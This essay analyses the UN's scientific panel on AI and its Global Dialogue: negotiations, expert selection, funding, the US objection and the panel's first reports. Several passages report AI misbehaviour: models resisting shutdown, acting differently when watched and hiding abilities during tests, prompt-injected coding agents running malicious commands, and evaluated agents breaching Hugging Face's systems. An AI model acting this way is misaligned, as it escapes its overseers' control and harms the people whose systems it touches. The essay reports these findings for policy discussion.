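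The submissions from CCIA, the industry association, show what at least part of the industry meant by governance. In its remarks to the stakeholder session of 18 February 2025, CCIA (2025) did not object to creating either the Panel or the Dialogue. It wanted the Dialogue to share good practice "without pushing for prescriptive recommendations" and to highlight AI's benefits for economic development. It proposed modelling the Panel on ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names, which governments advise but do not control. That would have given governments far less power than the IPCC, the model the G77 preferred.

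In its comments on the zero draft, CCIA went further and asked that governments and other stakeholders have an "equal opportunity to participate" in both bodies. CCIA did not call for binding rules on companies in either submission. These submissions therefore support Gómez's claim only if "governance" includes voluntary exchanges of good practice as well as regulation.

The Envoy article also reported that many technology leaders who recognised the dangers of AI were lobbying in Washington against regulating it. A company can oppose a law that would bind it and still support a UN forum that has no power over it, so Gómez may have accurately reported what companies told him, but he had little reason to treat it as a commitment.

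The industry got part of what it wanted. The Panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive". No seats are reserved for companies, but the EU said in June 2026 that many of the experts had ties to large technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. The experts serve in a personal capacity, so this is not the industry representation that CCIA had asked for.

Some companies have since become more outspoken at the UN. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Security Council on the risks of AI, according to El Plural's *OpenAI y Anthropic, sobre los riesgos de la IA ante la ONU* (2026). This fits Gómez's account better than the CCIA submissions do, but it happened more than a year after the interview and involved only two companies.

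### Was Washington following the talks?

According to Envoy's paraphrase, Gómez also assumed that Washington had supervised the American mission's part in the negotiations. The journalist immediately added that this "might be too much to assume". The United States had not yet confirmed an ambassador to the UN, but a mission without one can still receive instructions from its capital.

The American record at the UN also does not show who in Washington, if anyone, had followed the AI drafts in the seven months before the resolution passed. US diplomats were clearly paying attention on the day they let it pass, because they forced a vote on another text. In February 2026 the United States objected to the Panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate. Officials in Washington may have followed the talks and decided that a body with no powers was not worth opposing, then changed their minds. Or senior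 officials may have looked closely only when the 40 names came up for approval.

Gómez's assumption was reasonable for a diplomat, since governments normally instruct their missions on negotiations like this. But even if he was right, he could infer little from it about whether the United States would support the result.

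## What have the Panel and the Dialogue done since, and how well do the criticisms hold up?

The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, ten months after the Assembly adopted the resolution, and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva the following week. The experts have shown that they will write things that governments and AI companies may not like. But the Panel still depends on donations, some of its members work for large technology companies, and it is too early to tell whether governments will act on what it writes.

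### The open call and the vote on the experts

The UN launched the Dialogue at an informal meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, where Sánchez pledged Spain's €3 million and offered to host the Panel. The open call for experts drew more than 2,600 candidates, and the selection took until February. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates before Guterres recommended 40, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

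The Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, the most the resolution allows. Spain has one member, Román Orús, and Costa Rica has none. Most members are AI specialists, but the others include philosophers, doctors, lawyers and economists.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, for terms that end in February 2029. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 UN members did not vote. They probably did not oppose the appointments, because the G77 and China, with more than 130 members, supported the list in a joint statement.

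The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, as their co-chairs.

### The Madrid meeting and Spain's money

Spain did host the Panel's first in-person meeting, which opened in the Congress of Deputies on 22 April 2026, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). La Moncloa calls it the Panel's first meeting, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted in its first report that its members had already met in March.

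Bengio later told the Assembly that the members had used their three days in Madrid to discuss the report's structure and scope, with less than three months left before the deadline. They also set up a small editorial group for urgent decisions and discussed what to do if a member could not accept the final text.

Sánchez (2026), in *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain*, told the experts that five companies from a single country held almost 60% of the generative AI market and were forming an "oligarchy". He also described research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The models had referred to the people monitoring them as "watchers" in their reasoning, and behaved differently when they detected that they were being observed. The attack on American companies did not help the Panel look neutral, although the experts were not responsible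 for their host's speech.

It is less clear how much Spain has paid. The Panel's report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. It gives no amounts and does not separate money from help in kind, such as a venue. The list therefore shows that Spain has contributed something, but not that it has paid the full €3 million.

The doubts about voluntary funding have proved partly right. The donors are three governments and one foundation, a narrow base for a permanent body, and the Panel's secretariat acknowledged that without them the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". But no AI company is among the donors, so companies are not, so far, paying for an assessment of their own products.

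### How the experts worked

Bengio and Ressa briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, shortly before the report came out. According to the UN's automatic transcript, the members had split into seven working groups on subjects from AI science to child safety. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

At the end, each member could approve or reject the whole text. The report would have recorded any rejection, but there were none. Under this procedure, a single member cannot block a finding that most of the others accept.

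Ressa warned that consensus also has a drawback, because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, the report's warnings are the minimum that 40 people from very different countries could agree on.

Governments wanted different things from the Panel. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", especially for developing countries. India's representative wanted the experts to keep strictly to their mandate, avoid prescribing policy and give AI's benefits as much attention as its risks. Bengio sided with India on recommendations, saying the Panel would make none because otherwise it would quickly become politicised.

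### The risks in the first report

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, according to its web page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests. They could hide a dangerous ability until a test is over, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

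Outsiders also have trouble checking how safe AI models are. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, largely choose which results to share with governments, and set their own thresholds for when a model is too risky to release. No outside body verifies those thresholds. In 2025, 91% of notable AI models came from the private sector. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

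Some of the harms in the report have already happened. The Panel cited an estimate that people had turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries into sexualised deepfakes. It linked sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. In one study, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents would read, tricking the agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

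The evidence on jobs is more mixed. Employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The experts took this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

The report contains some policy advice, despite what Bengio had told the Assembly. The experts wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that banning minors from all generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and health care. These are mild judgements, and a report without any would be less useful to governments. But they come close to what India had asked the Panel to avoid.

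### The Dialogue in Geneva

Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. Six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations' *La ONU inaugura el Diálogo Global con un llamamiento urgente* (2026). Governments were the only group to make capacity-building a priority, while most other groups put safety first. In more than 500 submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue after July.

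The co-chairs completed their summary of the meeting in September. They noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

Civil society groups had feared that governments would sideline them. The preparations for Geneva were more open than that, since any organisation or individual could submit written views. But governments do not have to act on the submissions, and the number received does not show whether any had an effect.

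The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a better test. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs. They have to run the intergovernmental consultations on "common understandings" in time for the high-level review in September 2027, and other groups could lose influence during those consultations.

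### A warning about AI agents

The Panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Panel published the brief separately from its annual report, although the resolution had left it unclear whether this was allowed.

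Bengio said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now come together outside a laboratory. The immediate, fairly ordinary lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

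The brief partly makes up for the loss of early warnings and horizon scanning from the drafts. The experts can clearly respond to an event within months, but that doesn't mean they can foresee one. Thematic briefs are quicker than annual reports but get less scientific scrutiny, as Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for the developing countries, pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

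### The American objection

Before the vote in February, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Finally, she objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the experts.

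The replies mostly avoided the question of the UN's mandate. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, said developing countries needed impartial scientific advice to design their own policies. Mexico's representative praised the "reflection and diligence" behind the selection. Both regretted that there had been a vote, according to the United Nations.

The charge that the UN is trying to regulate AI is the weakest part of the objection, since neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make rules for anyone. It also fits badly with the fact that the United States sponsored an AI resolution in 2024 and let this one pass in August 2025. A different president was in office in 2024, but the administration that let this resolution pass is the same one that raised the objection.

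The worry about authoritarian influence was more reasonable, because the Panel has two Chinese members and one Russian. So far the published work does not support it. The first report warns that AI has made it easier to monitor whole populations, and that concentrated AI power could enable "authoritarian capture". The Chinese and Russian members did not reject that text, though they could have. They may have softened other passages before publication, but outsiders cannot check this.

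Lovelace had a better case on transparency. The UN described the review of candidates as independent, but all three reviewing bodies were part of the UN system. Knowing how many candidates there were does not help readers understand why these 40 were better than the 2,500 or so others.

Even where the objection is weak, it has practical consequences, because the US government has rejected the Panel and is the government best placed to act on its findings about leading AI companies.

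### Conflicts of interest

Ukraine abstained because the list included Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert on AI regulation and ethics. Its representative said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine did not object to the Panel itself, and on the same day it joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel.

Neznamov was still a member when the report came out in July. Ukraine's concern was legitimate, but a strict rule against such ties would affect other members too. According to Oweke, four of the 40 experts work mainly for big American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

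Ressa told the Assembly that members must keep disclosing their interests, and that the Panel strictly limits who can attend meetings or see documents. As UN "experts on mission", members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. These are sensible safeguards, but Ressa did not say that the public could see the disclosures. Without seeing them, nobody outside the Panel can judge whether Ukraine was right about Neznamov.

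The experts' willingness to criticise the industry is more encouraging. They named OpenAI in their first brief, and wrote in the report that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A panel controlled by companies would be unlikely to publish either. Still, a conflict of interest can also affect what the experts leave out, which is much harder to detect.

Oweke also argued that governments had adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The resolution does not explain how the Panel should set its working methods. In the IPCC, a plenary of governments decides such rules. In February, Britain's representative asked the new members to agree on and publish their procedures. Bengio answered some of the questions about procedure in a speech in June, but that does not adequately replace written rules.

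Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN, where agencies compete for money and mandates. Oweke reported that governments had not wanted the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide the secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The Panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. The three people who helped edit the report answered to the experts on its content.

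Two officials from the UN human rights office served as rapporteurs for the report. This partly meets Global Partners Digital's earlier request for a formal link to that office, but the resolution doesn't guarantee that the arrangement will continue.

### Military AI and reports that bind nobody

The exclusion of military AI has limited the Panel in the way critics expected. The summary of the first report attributes the misuse of AI to criminals and "novice private actors", not to armies or intelligence agencies. Sánchez told the experts in Madrid that AI was already ending lives in wars, a subject they are not allowed to take up.

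The boundary will be hard to maintain. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that one local failure could spread across borders, and suggested that countries may have to treat AI safety as part of their shared security rather than leave it to companies. An AI agent that can break into a company's systems could also do so on behalf of a government, so experts who study the agent's risks to companies also learn how governments could use it, even if they don't write about that.

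It is too soon to judge whether non-binding reports will change what governments do. At the launch of the first report, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026), but five months is very little time for a report to affect a law or a budget. The Panel's advantage is speed. It wrote its first report in about three months, while the IPCC takes six or seven years per cycle and has its drafts reviewed much more thoroughly. Governments could not rewrite the Panel's findings, and none has formally accepted them. In May 2027, governments will have a second report as they try to agree on their priorities, and it should then be easier to see whether they are using the evidence.
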